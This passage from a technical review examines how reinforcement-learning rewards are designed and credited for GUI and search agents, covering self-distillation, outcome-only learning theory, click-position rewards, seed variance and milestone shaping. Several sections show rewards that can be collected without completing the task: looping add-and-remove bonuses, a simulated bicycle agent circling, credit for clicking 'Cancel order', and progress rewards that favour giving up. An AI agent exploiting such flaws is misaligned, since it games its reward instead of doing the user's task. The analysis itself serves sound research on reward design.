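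Yin and colleagues trained agents to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit beat the best of the competing training methods, which included GiGPO, by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set had only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions, but leads of 4.9 and 4.7 points on two other search benchmarks support this result.

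The method's assumptions suit these agents, which issue search queries, better than agents that operate screens. It treats two searches as matching if they return largely the same documents, a looser test than requiring identical screens. It also assumes that turns contribute independently to the outcome. On an interface they often don't. For example, typing the right postcode achieves nothing unless the agent later clicks "Save". If attempt 3, 6 or 7 cited its correct click on the 3 March order, that click would lose its boost in the successful attempts too.

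### Self-distillation: a signal for every token

Each step consists of many tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time. Self-distillation gives each token its own training signal by running the same model twice. One copy, the teacher, receives a hint about what to do, while the other, the student, receives only the agent's normal input. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's.

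Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions*, apply this to phone agents with GUI-SD-v2. They found that a model often ignores the hint, for example by opening Chrome when the hint points to a recipe app, so their first stage trains it to use hints. A stronger model, Kimi-K3, finds a wrong step in a failed attempt and supplies the correct action with an explanation. The agent then tries that step several times, with the explanation provided in half of the tries, and earns reward for correct format and for matching the correct action.

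In the second stage, Kimi-K3 writes two hints for every step of the agent's own attempts. One concerns what to do next, and its signal covers the tokens of the agent's reasoning and action. The other concerns what to remember, such as a due date that the agent will need in another app, and covers only the tokens of the agent's notes. For a set M of covered tokens, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_j^{\text{student}} \,\|\, p_j^{\text{teacher}}\right)$$

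where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities for token j are from the teacher's.

GUI-SD-v2 had higher success rates on AndroidWorld and MobileWorld than four baselines, including GRPO and direct imitation, that used the same tasks and the same Kimi-K3 supervision. But the GRPO baseline was rewarded for matching Kimi-K3's action at each step, so the experiment does not compare self-distillation with training on a success reward. The finer signal in GUI-SD-v2 comes from a more capable model that comments on every step rather than from task outcomes, and the first stage also adds an action reward.

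Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBSD*, use the two copies in a way that keeps the success reward in charge. Their teacher sees the verified answer to a search question. For each turn, they compare how probable the turn is with and without that knowledge:

$$s_t = \log p(a_t \mid \text{history, answer}) - \log p(a_t \mid \text{history})$$

If the answer makes the turn more likely, the turn probably helped. PBSD then increases the turn's credit if the attempt succeeded or reduces its penalty if the attempt failed, within fixed limits. It does not train the student to copy the teacher.

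On 300 questions from the BrowseComp benchmark, PBSD scored 35.8%, GRPO 32.3%, and ordinary self-distillation 30.2%, barely above the starting model's 29.8%. Tian and colleagues warn that a student that imitates a teacher that has the answer can learn shortcuts that won't work without it. Search questions also have a short answer that can be given to the teacher. For the lamp task, a developer would instead have to describe the correct final state of the order, and it is unclear from these results how well that would work.

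### Do outcomes contain enough information?

All these methods are designed to recover information about steps from limited feedback. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask how much a learner loses in principle if it sees only the total reward of each attempt, not the reward of each step.

They consider a fixed dataset D of attempts, each H steps long, collected by one policy, π_off. The learner looks for a function r̂ that assigns a reward to each step so that the sum over an attempt comes as close as possible to the recorded total. It can then use r̂ as a substitute for real step labels. Let J(π) be the true expected reward of some other policy π, and J_r̂(π) the value that the learned rewards predict. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

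$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|D|}}$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of reward functions that the learner considers, which must include the true one, and the symbol ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The crucial quantity is C, the coverage:

$$C(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}}) = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s_h,a_h)}$$

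The numerator is the probability that the new policy is in state s at step h and takes action a, and the denominator is the same probability for the policy that collected the data. If a better agent would often do something that the dataset hardly contains, C is large and the guarantee is weak.

The result is surprising because the learned function could overvalue the third step of an attempt, undervalue the ninth, and still get the total right. The proof limits this kind of cancellation by using the fact that different attempts pass through the same states, which GiGPO also uses. If many attempts reach and leave the orders page by different routes, the errors before the page would have to cancel the errors after it in every combination, which is possible only if both are nearly constant across routes.

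Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step labels probably reflects weaknesses in the training algorithms, not missing information in the outcomes. The theorem rules out a data requirement that grows exponentially with length, but the requirement can still be large. The error is proportional to H^{3/2}, so the data needed grows as H³. Going from 12 steps to 250 multiplies the bound's requirement by about 9,000 if C stays the same. This is a worst-case bound, and real tasks may need far less.

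They also prove that a developer can build sound step rewards from outcomes by restarting the task from intermediate states and counting successes. The reward should be the step's advantage, the change it makes to the chance of success. If a step raises that chance from 40% to 55%, the reward should be 0.15. Rewarding the chance of success itself can favour a worse policy. For example, rewarding the agent with 0.55 for each step in the new state could encourage it to stay there. Restarting requires many extra runs, and Feng and colleagues designed GiGPO to avoid it.

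### Coverage when an agent rarely succeeds

For a success reward, coverage has a simple lower limit. Suppose the current agent succeeds with probability p and the agent the developer wants would succeed with probability q. Every success ends in one of the state–action pairs that earn the reward. The desired agent reaches this set with probability q and the current one with probability p, so at least one pair in the set must have a ratio of q/p or more. Hence

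$$C \ge \frac{q}{p}$$

If q is 90%, C is at least 1.8 for an agent that succeeds half the time, 18 at a success rate of 5%, and 900 at 0.1%. If the agent never succeeds, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. An agent with a low success rate therefore either fails the assumption or meets it but needs more data as success becomes rarer.

Developers can improve coverage by teaching the agent from demonstrations and choosing tasks within its reach. In the last round of reinforcement learning for *Qwen-CUA*, the average score on training tasks rose from about 0.49 to 0.64. These scores include partial credit, so they are not exact success rates, but they suggest that the lower limit on C was modest on those tasks. That limit could still be large for a step the agent seldom takes.

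Partial observability makes the assumption harder to meet. Jia and colleagues point out that when a language model's state includes all the text so far, covering the states means covering whole trajectories. Interface agents have much the same difficulty because they choose actions based on the history of the attempt. Suppose a competent agent takes each action on a route 95% of the time and the current agent 80%. The competent agent is then about 8 times as likely to follow a 12-step route, since (0.95/0.80)¹² ≈ 8, and about 5 × 10¹⁸ times as likely to follow a 250-step route. The theorem is useful for long interface tasks only if a compact description, such as the current page and the order it belongs to, can replace the history.

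Learning from step labels still requires coverage, since its usual guarantees depend on the same ratio. But the theorem applies to a fixed dataset, and an agent in training keeps collecting new attempts. If all eight attempts at a task fail, a success reward gives GiGPO, STEPO and Self-Credit nothing to redistribute. A reward for reaching the right order's address form could still distinguish better failures from worse ones and lead the agent towards states it has rarely visited.

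## Splitting the reward for one action

An agent that never completes a task can still learn from single steps. People have recorded many demonstrations on phones and websites, and a developer can turn each recorded step into a training example. The agent receives the instruction, the earlier actions and the screenshot, and proposes several next actions. A fixed rule scores each proposal by comparing it with the demonstrator's action. GRPO treats the proposals as its group, so it computes an advantage for each action rather than for a whole attempt.

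### Format, type and value

The rule usually has separate terms for the format of the output, the type of action and its value, which is the detail that completes the action, such as the position of a click or the text to type. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiconAgent*, add the three together:

$$r = r^f + r^t + r^v$$

The format term rᶠ rewards output that has the required structure of reasoning followed by an action. The type term rᵗ is 1 if the agent chose the same type of action as the demonstrator and 0 otherwise. The value term rᵛ depends on the type. A click scores 1 − d, where d is its distance from the recorded click. A scroll scores 1 if it goes in the recorded direction, and an action with no value, such as "back", scores 1 if its type is right. Typed text scores 1 if its F1 score, a measure of overlap with the recorded text, is above 0.5.

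Suppose the lamp agent has opened the 3 March order, and the demonstrator next clicked the centre of "Change address". The screen is 1,280 pixels wide, and the centre of "Cancel order" is 140 pixels to the right of that click. If d is measured as a fraction of the screen's width, three proposals would score as follows.

| Proposed action | Format | Type | Value | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
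| Click "Change address" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.77 |
| Click "Cancel order" | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 2.89 | +0.65 |
| Scroll up to check the order date | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 |

Training on this group would make the agent more likely to cancel the order and less likely to make a harmless check. Even in a group of eight with six correct clicks, one click on "Cancel order" and one scroll, the cancelling click would get an advantage of +0.23. If the value term gave 1 for hitting the right button and 0 for missing it, the three totals would be 3, 2 and 1, and the cancelling click would get an advantage of zero. It still wouldn't be penalized, because it gets full credit for format and type.

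The text rule is also lenient. "81 Mill Lane" shares two of its three words with "18 Mill Lane", so its word-level F1 score is 0.67 and it earns the full point despite the wrong house number.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter agent this way on about 3,000 samples. It got 52.4% of steps right on AndroidControl-High, a set of recorded phone tasks, and 50.1% on another set, GUI-Odyssey. They varied how the agent used its history but did not vary the reward, so the contribution of each reward term is unknown.

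### Four ways to score a click

Click position has received the most attention, partly because clicks are common. They make up around 60% of the 81,000 training steps that Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled for *GUI-Libra*. Finding the right place on the screen is called grounding, and researchers often train and test this skill separately.

The simplest position reward is a binary hit. If B is the rectangle that an annotator drew around the target, a click at (x, y) earns

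$$r_{\text{hit}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } (x,y) \in B\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Another option is to have the model predict a whole box P and to reward its overlap with B, usually measured as intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(P,B) = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap B)}{\text{area}(P \cup B)}$$

Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, object that a binary hit pays as much for the edge of a button as for its centre. They pay more towards the centre:

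$$r = \begin{cases}1 + e^{-C d^2} & \text{if } (x,y) \in B\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad d = \max\left(\frac{|x-c_x|}{w/2}, \frac{|y-c_y|}{h/2}\right)$$

Here (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the target, w and h are its width and height, and C sets how quickly the bonus falls. The distance d is 0 at the centre and 1 everywhere along the edge.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, also pay for clicks outside the box. They replace the box with a two-dimensional Gaussian, a smooth hill that is highest at the centre of the target and wider for larger targets. The model predicts a box, and the first of two terms depends on the centre of that box, (x, y):

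$$r_{\text{point}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x-c_x)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(y-c_y)^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma_x = \frac{w}{2},\; \sigma_y = \frac{h}{2}$$

The second term turns the predicted box into a Gaussian in the same way and measures how far the two hills overlap:

$$r_{\text{coverage}} = \int \sqrt{\mathcal{N}_P(\mathbf{z})\,\mathcal{N}_B(\mathbf{z})}\;d\mathbf{z}$$

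where 𝒩_P and 𝒩_B are the two Gaussians and **z** runs over all points on the screen. The total reward is the sum of the two terms, at most 2.

The comparison assumes that both buttons in the lamp example are 120 pixels wide and 40 high, and 20 pixels apart. All the clicks in this table are at the correct height but too far to the right. The UI-AGILE column uses C = 1. For the overlap and GUI-G² columns, the predicted box is the correct size and centred on the click.

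| Distance from the centre of "Change address" | Binary hit | Overlap | UI-AGILE | HiconAgent (1 − d) | GUI-G² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 50 pixels (inside the button) | 1 | 0.41 | 1.50 | 0.96 | 1.62 |
| 65 pixels (5 pixels outside) | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.42 |
| 140 pixels (centre of "Cancel order") | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 600 pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.000004 |

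Small differences between reward formulas can matter, and the formula in a paper does not always match the code. *SE-GUI*, an earlier system, also includes a distance term in its reward. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the SE-GUI paper gives this term as (1 − d/d_max)², while the released code computes 1 − (d/d_max)². For a click halfway to the farthest corner, the paper's formula gives 0.25 and the code gives 0.75.

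### Why a near miss gives no signal

Suppose the agent proposes eight clicks, four of them 5 pixels outside the button and four of them 600 pixels away. With a binary reward, all eight get 0, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Under GUI-G², the near misses get an advantage of about +1 and the distant clicks about −1, which moves the agent towards the button. If one of the eight clicks had hit, a binary reward would give a signal, but it would penalize all seven misses equally, whatever their distance.

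Lian and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained on two screenshots at a time, and in the first pass through the data, both screenshots had at least one hit in only 61.8% of pairs. Between 19.1% and 38.2% of the screenshots therefore gave no signal, depending on whether one or both screenshots failed in the remaining pairs. The UI-AGILE formula does not help here because it gives no reward outside the box. Lian and colleagues instead crop the screenshot to a smaller area that contains the target and let the agent try again, up to four attempts in total. With the 3-billion-parameter model, cropping improved accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution professional software, by 12.4%, and the new formula improved it by 10%.

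A smooth reward also has a weakness, because it measures distance, not consequences. If four clicks land on "Cancel order" and four land 600 pixels away, GUI-G² gives the clicks that cancel the order about +1.

### How much the Gaussian reward gains

Tang and colleagues used different position rewards to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, on about 100,000 examples. They tested the resulting models on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark with 1,272 targets to find in phone, desktop and web screenshots.

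| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Binary hit | 87.4% |
| 1 if overlap exceeds 0.5 | 85.8% |
| Both of these | 86.5% |
| Gaussian, paid only inside the box | 88.4% |
| Gaussian of one fixed width for all targets | 87.8% |
| Full GUI-G² | 93.3% |

GUI-G² beat the best binary reward by 5.9 points. The version that gives reward only inside the box gained only 1 point, which supports the argument that the benefit comes from rewarding near misses. But a smooth reward is evidently not enough, because a Gaussian that ignored the target's size did hardly better than a binary hit-or-miss reward.

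The size of the gain is doubtful because the baseline is weak. Tang and colleagues list the same model at 88.8% without this training, so training on a binary hit apparently made it worse. Other teams get good results from a binary reward. In *GTA1*, Yan Yang, Dongxu Li and colleagues (2025) used it alone to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which reached 92.4% on ScreenSpot-v2. On ScreenSpot-Pro, their model scored 50.1% and GUI-G² scored 47.5%. GTA1 started from a model already trained to operate interfaces and used different data, so these scores can't be used to rank the two rewards. They do suggest that a well-run binary baseline would come much closer to GUI-G² than Tang and colleagues' baseline did at 87.4%.

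The GTA1 team also tried adding other terms to the binary hit. The third benchmark in their results, OSWorld-G, tests grounding on Linux desktops.

| Reward | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-v2 | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 50.1% | 92.4% | 67.7% |
| Hit and format | 46.9% | 93.2% | 67.0% |
| Hit and overlap | 42.2% | 89.2% | 59.2% |
| Hit, overlap and format | 44.5% | 89.3% | 59.9% |

Rewarding overlap lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, plausibly because they score only the click, so learning to outline the box does not raise the score. But in GUI-G², the coverage term seemed to help slightly, since accuracy fell to 92.1% without it.

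The effect of a format term depends on what format it requires. In GTA1, the term required the model to reason in words before it clicked, and accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by 3.2 points. When Tang and colleagues made their model reason first, its score on ScreenSpot-v2 fell from 93.3% to 88.7%. When they instead added a format term that only required four numbers in the right layout, the score barely changed, at 93.2%. A format term may therefore change how the agent reasons as well as how it presents its output.

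Researchers have not settled on one design. In 2026, *POINTS-GUI-G* used a plain binary hit, *AdaZoom-GUI* combined a hit with overlap, and *GUI-AC* adopted both Gaussian terms from GUI-G². *GUI-C²* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) combined format, a hit, a Gaussian distance bonus and overlap. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but it also zooms in on small targets. Without zooming, the 3-billion-parameter version fell from 46.4% to 37.0%, so the 50.8% is weak evidence about the reward.

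### Clicks that miss the box and still work

All these rewards assume that the annotated box is the only right place to click, but web pages often have several. In a list of orders, clicking either the picture of the lamp or its name may open the order. If the annotator drew the box around the name, a click on the picture counts as a miss.

In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by carrying out the clicks. They ran Gitea, a site for hosting code, and Oscar, an online shop, on their own machines. Their software clicks a point in a real browser and records the result, such as a new page, a dialog or a visible change. It blocks any request that would alter the server, so every click starts from the same state. A click is correct if it has the same result as clicking the annotated target.

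They tested three grounding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including GTA1, on 3,586 targets in Gitea and 1,147 in Oscar. On Gitea, 18–21% of the clicks that missed the box did what the instruction asked, compared with 30–38% on Oscar. Counting these clicks as correct raised each model's accuracy by about two points. The instructions named the text on the target, which might have made duplicates unusually easy to confuse, so the researchers had another model rewrite the instructions as ordinary requests. With the rewritten instructions, the shares were 14.3% on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar.

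The problem is largely confined to the web. The researchers also examined 360 rejected clicks from 11 models on ScreenSpot-v2, judging them by eye because screenshots don't respond to clicks. They accepted 14.4% of the rejected clicks on web pages but only about 1% on phone and desktop screens, where a control usually has a single clickable area.

If so many correct clicks are wrongly rejected because they fall outside the annotated box, rewarding them should improve training. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,589 Gitea targets, 313 of which had at least one equivalent elsewhere on the page. One version earned 1 only for clicking inside the annotated box, while the other also earned 1 for clicking an equivalent element. They trained each version with three random seeds, which determine the chance events in a training run, and averaged the results.

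| Test set | Before training | Box reward | Reward that credits equivalents | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea, unseen page layouts | 78.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% | −0.18 |
| Oscar | 91.0% | 89.6% | 89.7% | +0.06 |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 75.0% | 80.5% | 80.4% | −0.08 |
| Mind2Web (recorded web tasks) | 83.7% | 86.5% | 86.7% | +0.23 |

The more accurate reward gave no stable gain. A third version kept the box reward but reduced the penalty for misses, as Yang and colleagues propose in *GUI-Libra*. Its final scores were within half a point of the box reward's on every test set.

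The likely reason is that the model had little left to learn about duplicates. On the 96 unseen Gitea targets with interchangeable copies, it reached the right result 92% of the time before training, and every trained version did so every time. The models trained on the box reward did not learn to prefer the annotated copy. This makes sense if the annotator's choice of copy follows no pattern the model could learn, because the wrong zeros then act as noise that averages out. Yuan and colleagues point out that this ceiling limits what their test can show, and that larger models or longer training might benefit from the extra credit.

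The box reward also improved ScreenSpot-v2 accuracy by 5.5 points in this experiment. This is further reason to distrust the GUI-G² baseline, in which a binary hit reward seemed to hurt performance.

### How much of a gain is chance

The averages hide large differences between training runs. On ScreenSpot-v2, the individual scores were:

| Seed | Box reward | Reward that credits equivalents | Difference (points) |
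|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 79.95% | 81.37% | +1.42 |
| 43 | 81.29% | 81.05% | −0.24 |
| 44 | 80.19% | 78.77% | −1.42 |

If Yuan and colleagues had stopped after their first seed, 42, they could have reported a statistically significant gain (p = 0.03). With seed 44, the box reward won by the same margin, also significantly (p = 0.02). The usual test measures whether two trained models differ by more than the choice of test questions would explain, so it can't show whether the same reward would win again in a new training run.

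Changing only the seed moved the score by up to 2.6 points. Yuan and colleagues then collected 58 published comparisons between a new model and the strongest earlier model of the same size, and found a median gap of 1.15 points. The new model led in 38 of them, but in 21 of those 38 its lead was no larger than the 1.42-point gap that reversed between seeds 42 and 44. None of the 29 papers they reviewed reported how much its ScreenSpot-v2 score varied between runs.

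A one-point gain from a single run is therefore very weak evidence for a new reward. The 1.2 points attributed to the coverage term in GUI-G² could easily be chance, as could the 0.8 points that the format term added to GTA1's ScreenSpot-v2 score. GUI-G²'s 5.9-point lead over a binary hit reward is probably too large to be chance, as are GTA1's losses of about 8 points on two benchmarks from rewarding overlap. But repeating a run with new seeds doesn't correct for a badly tuned baseline. Yuan and colleagues also measured the noise on only one small model with about 400 training updates, so its size may differ in other setups.

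### Agreement with a recording is not success

Like all the terms in this family, even better position rewards measure agreement with a recorded step and never check whether the task succeeded. In attempt 3 of the lamp task, the agent takes nine correct steps but then stops without saving, so the address stays the same and the task fails. Scored against a recording of attempt 1, each correct step earns up to 3 points and the stop earns 1 for its format, so the attempt can still earn 28 of 30 possible points.

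In *GUI-Libra*, Yang and colleagues analyse when agreement with recordings does predict success. Let M be the probability that the agent repeats the recorded action on a recorded screen, and η the probability that it takes a different action that is also valid. For a task of H steps, they prove that the agent's success rate J satisfies

$$J \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

C is the same kind of coverage ratio as in Jia and colleagues' theorem, but for states instead of state–action pairs. If C is 1, its best possible value, and 99% of the agent's actions are valid, the formula guarantees a success rate of at least 88% on a 12-step task. On a 250-step task, the formula guarantees nothing because its right-hand side is negative.

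The reward only raises M. If M rises because the agent swaps its own valid actions for the demonstrator's, η falls by the same amount and the guarantee does not improve. A zero reward therefore doesn't distinguish a wrong action from a valid alternative, and training on it can penalize good alternative routes. C becomes a problem if every demonstrator opened the right order straight away, because the recordings then never show the newer order's page. An agent that lands there has had no practice at going back, and the theorem no longer applies because C would be infinite. Many recent systems drop the penalty for drifting from the reference model, but Yang and colleagues recommend keeping it because it limits how far the agent strays from the recorded states.

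Results on live tasks are consistent with this. GTA1 trained a model on recorded phone tasks with and without reasoning before each action. Click accuracy on the recordings was similar, but success on AndroidWorld, where the agent must complete tasks on a running phone system, was 44% with reasoning and 39% without.

Training on recordings can still produce a better agent. Yang and colleagues highlight two GUI-Libra models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, that improved on their starting models by 15.6 and 12.2 points on AndroidWorld without any practice on live interfaces. Those gains include the effect of supervised training on carefully filtered demonstrations, so only part of them can come from the step rewards.

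## Rewarding milestones and verified progress

An agent that finds the right order and fills in the address form but never saves it earns no success reward. Developers can add rewards for such partial progress, a practice called reward shaping. These extra rewards should speed up learning, but an agent may also find ways to collect them without completing the task.

### A bonus that pays for going in circles

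Suppose the agent has to buy a desk lamp from the web shop. The developer pays 1 for a completed purchase and a bonus of 0.1 whenever the agent adds the lamp to its cart, but charges nothing for taking it out. Adding and removing the lamp take one step each. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that keeps doing this forever earns

$$0.1\,(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots)=\frac{0.1}{1-\gamma^2}\approx 5.03$$

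The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the purchase, and only once. Even with the lamp in the cart and the checkout button on the screen, it would receive more reward by taking the lamp out and starting again, so the best policy under this reward is never to buy anything.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

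Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to pay for progress without creating such loops. The developer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that should be higher for more promising states. An action that leads from s to s′ then earns the bonus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the developer chooses a poor potential. They also proved that no other form of bonus guarantees this unless the developer knows more about the task.

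In the shop, let Φ be 0.1 when the lamp is in the cart and 0 otherwise. Adding the lamp now earns 0.99 × 0.1 − 0, or 0.099. Removing it earns 0.99 × 0 − 0.1, or −0.1. The removal comes one step later, so its discounted value is −0.099 and the loop's total reward is zero.

### The potential at the end

The same cancellation happens over a whole attempt. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the rewards of an attempt that ends in state s_N. Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

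$$\text{shaped total} = \text{original total} + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, but the final potential can, because the agent's actions determine where the attempt ends. Grześ gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. For any discount factor above about 0.1, the potentials make the agent prefer the ending with no reward.

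The guarantee therefore holds only if the potential is zero wherever an attempt stops, including when it runs out of steps. An agent that reaches the step limit with the lamp in its cart must lose the 0.1 on its last step. The same state can keep its usual potential in attempts that continue past it.

A good potential speeds up learning. Klassen points out that learning would be easy if the potential equaled the reward the best policy can still expect, because the agent would no longer need to look ahead. Ng and colleagues also built potentials from subgoals. In one of their test problems, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order on a grid, and the potential rose with each flag. A milestone reward for an interface agent applies the same idea to screens.

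Basic GRPO, however, can't learn anything from bonuses that keep this guarantee. Without discounting, and with a final potential of zero, the bonuses in every attempt add up to −Φ(s₀). All attempts in a group start from the same state, so subtracting the group's mean removes the bonus. In the lamp group, the partial credit of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for attempts 3, 6 and 7 would return to zero. This shaping can help only methods that use the reward of each step separately, such as PPO with its critic. To make basic GRPO learn from a group of failures, a developer has to let some failed attempts keep part of their bonus, which gives up the guarantee.

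### Checking progress in the database

A potential is only as good as its measure of progress. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures progress on artificial websites whose databases the training software can read. A language model generated 500 sites of 15 to 30 pages each, covering six fields, including shopping, banking and healthcare. Initially, only 48.6% of the tasks on these sites had a working solution. Automated checks and repairs raised this to 94.8%.

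One raw site shows why the repairs matter for the reward. The task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30, but the mouse was priced at $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. "Add to cart" changed the visible page but left the cart in the database empty, and no button could place the order. A reward based on the screen would have rewarded the agent for adding a mouse that never reached the cart.

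After the repairs, the software turns the condition for completing the task into a list of checks on the database, the session and the page. For the mouse, it checks whether the agent has visited the product, whether the price is within the limit, whether the right item is in the cart, whether the checkout form is valid, and whether the order is placed. Each check φᵢ returns 1 or 0 and has a weight wᵢ. Progress in state s is the weighted share of checks that pass:

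$$\Psi(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The agent never sees these checks. After each step from s to s′, it receives

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{task complete in } s'] + \alpha\,\big(\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)\big) - \beta\,\epsilon - \eta$$

The first term is the success reward, and the second rewards the change in progress. The third applies when ε is 1, which means the agent's action led to a database change that the simulator rejected as invalid. The last is a small penalty for every step. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.2 and η to 0.01.

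If the five checks for the mouse have equal weights, each is worth 0.1. Adding the mouse to the cart earns 0.1 and removing it loses 0.1, so each time the agent does both, it loses a net 0.02 from step penalties.

Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train a model with fewer than 10 million parameters to choose among the actions available on a page. On sites it had not seen in training, it completed 58.7% of tasks with the dense reward and 42.6% without it, averaged over three random seeds. This is strong evidence that the dense reward helps in their simulator. But the quality of the sites mattered at least as much. When the researchers kept the dense reward but removed the check for impossible tasks, success fell to 38.5%.

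The benefit was smaller on benchmarks that other researchers had built. The ranges in this table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Repaired sites, success reward only | Repaired sites, full reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (180 compatible tasks) | 14.7% ± 2.5 | 18.6% ± 2.8 |
| WebShop | 37.2% ± 2.8 | 43.8% ± 3.0 |
| MiniWoB++ | 48.5% ± 3.1 | 55.4% ± 3.1 |

The gain was 16 points on the artificial sites and 4 to 7 points elsewhere, and the intervals for WebArena overlap. The experiment also doesn't show how much benefit to expect with a large vision-language model, which has already learned what a checkout page is for.

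### Why the theorem does not quite apply

The progress term resembles potential-based shaping, but it uses the plain difference Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), even though PPO discounts later rewards by 0.99 per step. An agent that adds the mouse and removes it one step later gains 0.1 and loses a discounted 0.099. The net gain of 0.001 is harmless here because the step penalties are about 20 times as large.

The more important difference is that a failed attempt keeps the reward for its progress. Without discounting, the progress terms add up to α(Ψ(s_N) − Ψ(s₀)), and no final term cancels this sum. An agent that meets four of the five conditions for the mouse but never places the order keeps a reward of 0.4, before step penalties.

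This could make an agent too cautious. Suppose it has met those four conditions and then finds that it must log in to place the order, and that logging in empties the cart and the form. If it does nothing more, it keeps 0.4. If it logs in and starts again, it earns 1.5 in total if it succeeds, but only 0.2 if it runs out of steps with the cart still empty. Ignoring step costs and discounting, logging in is better only if

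$$1.5\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) > 0.4$$

where p is the chance of success. The agent would therefore give up whenever p is below about 15%. With a success reward alone, or with progress that the agent pays back at the end, it would take any chance above zero.

Zhang and colleagues do not report whether their agents behave like this. They found that final progress predicted success well in partly trained agents, but this doesn't show that the reward and the success rate always favour the same policy. Setting the final potential to zero and discounting the difference would restore the guarantee for the progress term. The step penalty and the penalty for rejected changes would still alter the best policy, as the researchers intended.

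### Milestones taken from successful attempts

Most real apps do not let a training system read their databases at every step. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, instead take milestones from the agent's own successes. When the agent first completes a task, their method, ADMIRE, gives the record of that attempt to GPT-4o, which writes a short list of essential steps. Later successes can change the list if they reveal a better route, such as using a search box instead of scrolling.

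During training, the agent describes each action in words. A small language model, Sentence-BERT, turns this description and the next milestone on the list into vectors and computes their cosine similarity, a measure of how close the two texts are in meaning. If the similarity is above 0.75, the system counts the milestone as reached and moves on to the next one, so the agent can't skip ahead.

This matching is fast but fairly rough. On 500 pairs that people had labelled, it was right 81.3% of the time and took 11 seconds, while GPT-4o was right 85.4% of the time and took 780 seconds. It compares descriptions of actions, not their results. GPT-4o replaces details such as names and dates with placeholders, so a milestone for the lamp task might read "Open the order from \<Date\>". Attempt 4, which changed the address on the wrong order, would probably match this milestone and could match all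 the others.

Zheng and colleagues treat successes and failures differently. In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn a milestone reward, equal to the similarity score. In a failed one, every step earns a base reward for progress, and steps that reach a milestone earn a bonus on top:

$$R_{\text{mil}} = \frac{k}{K} + 0.5 \times \text{similarity (only if the step reaches a milestone)}$$

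K is the number of milestones, and k is the number reached. The system multiplies the milestone reward by a weight that starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% per training epoch. It then adds the success reward, which every step of a successful attempt receives, and subtracts 0.5 for an invalid command.

The paper defines k in two ways. In the text, k is the number of milestones reached in the whole attempt. In the pseudocode, it is a running count. The difference shows in attempt 3 of the lamp task, which fills in the right form but stops without saving. Suppose the four milestones are opening the order, clicking "New address", typing the postcode and clicking "Save", and that every match has a similarity of 0.9. At the initial weight of 0.3, the rewards are:

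| Step in attempt 3 | Milestone reached | Reward, running count | Reward, whole-attempt count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3: account icon, orders page, scroll | None | 0 | 0.225 |
| 4: open the 3 March order | First | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 5: click "Change address" | None | 0.075 | 0.225 |
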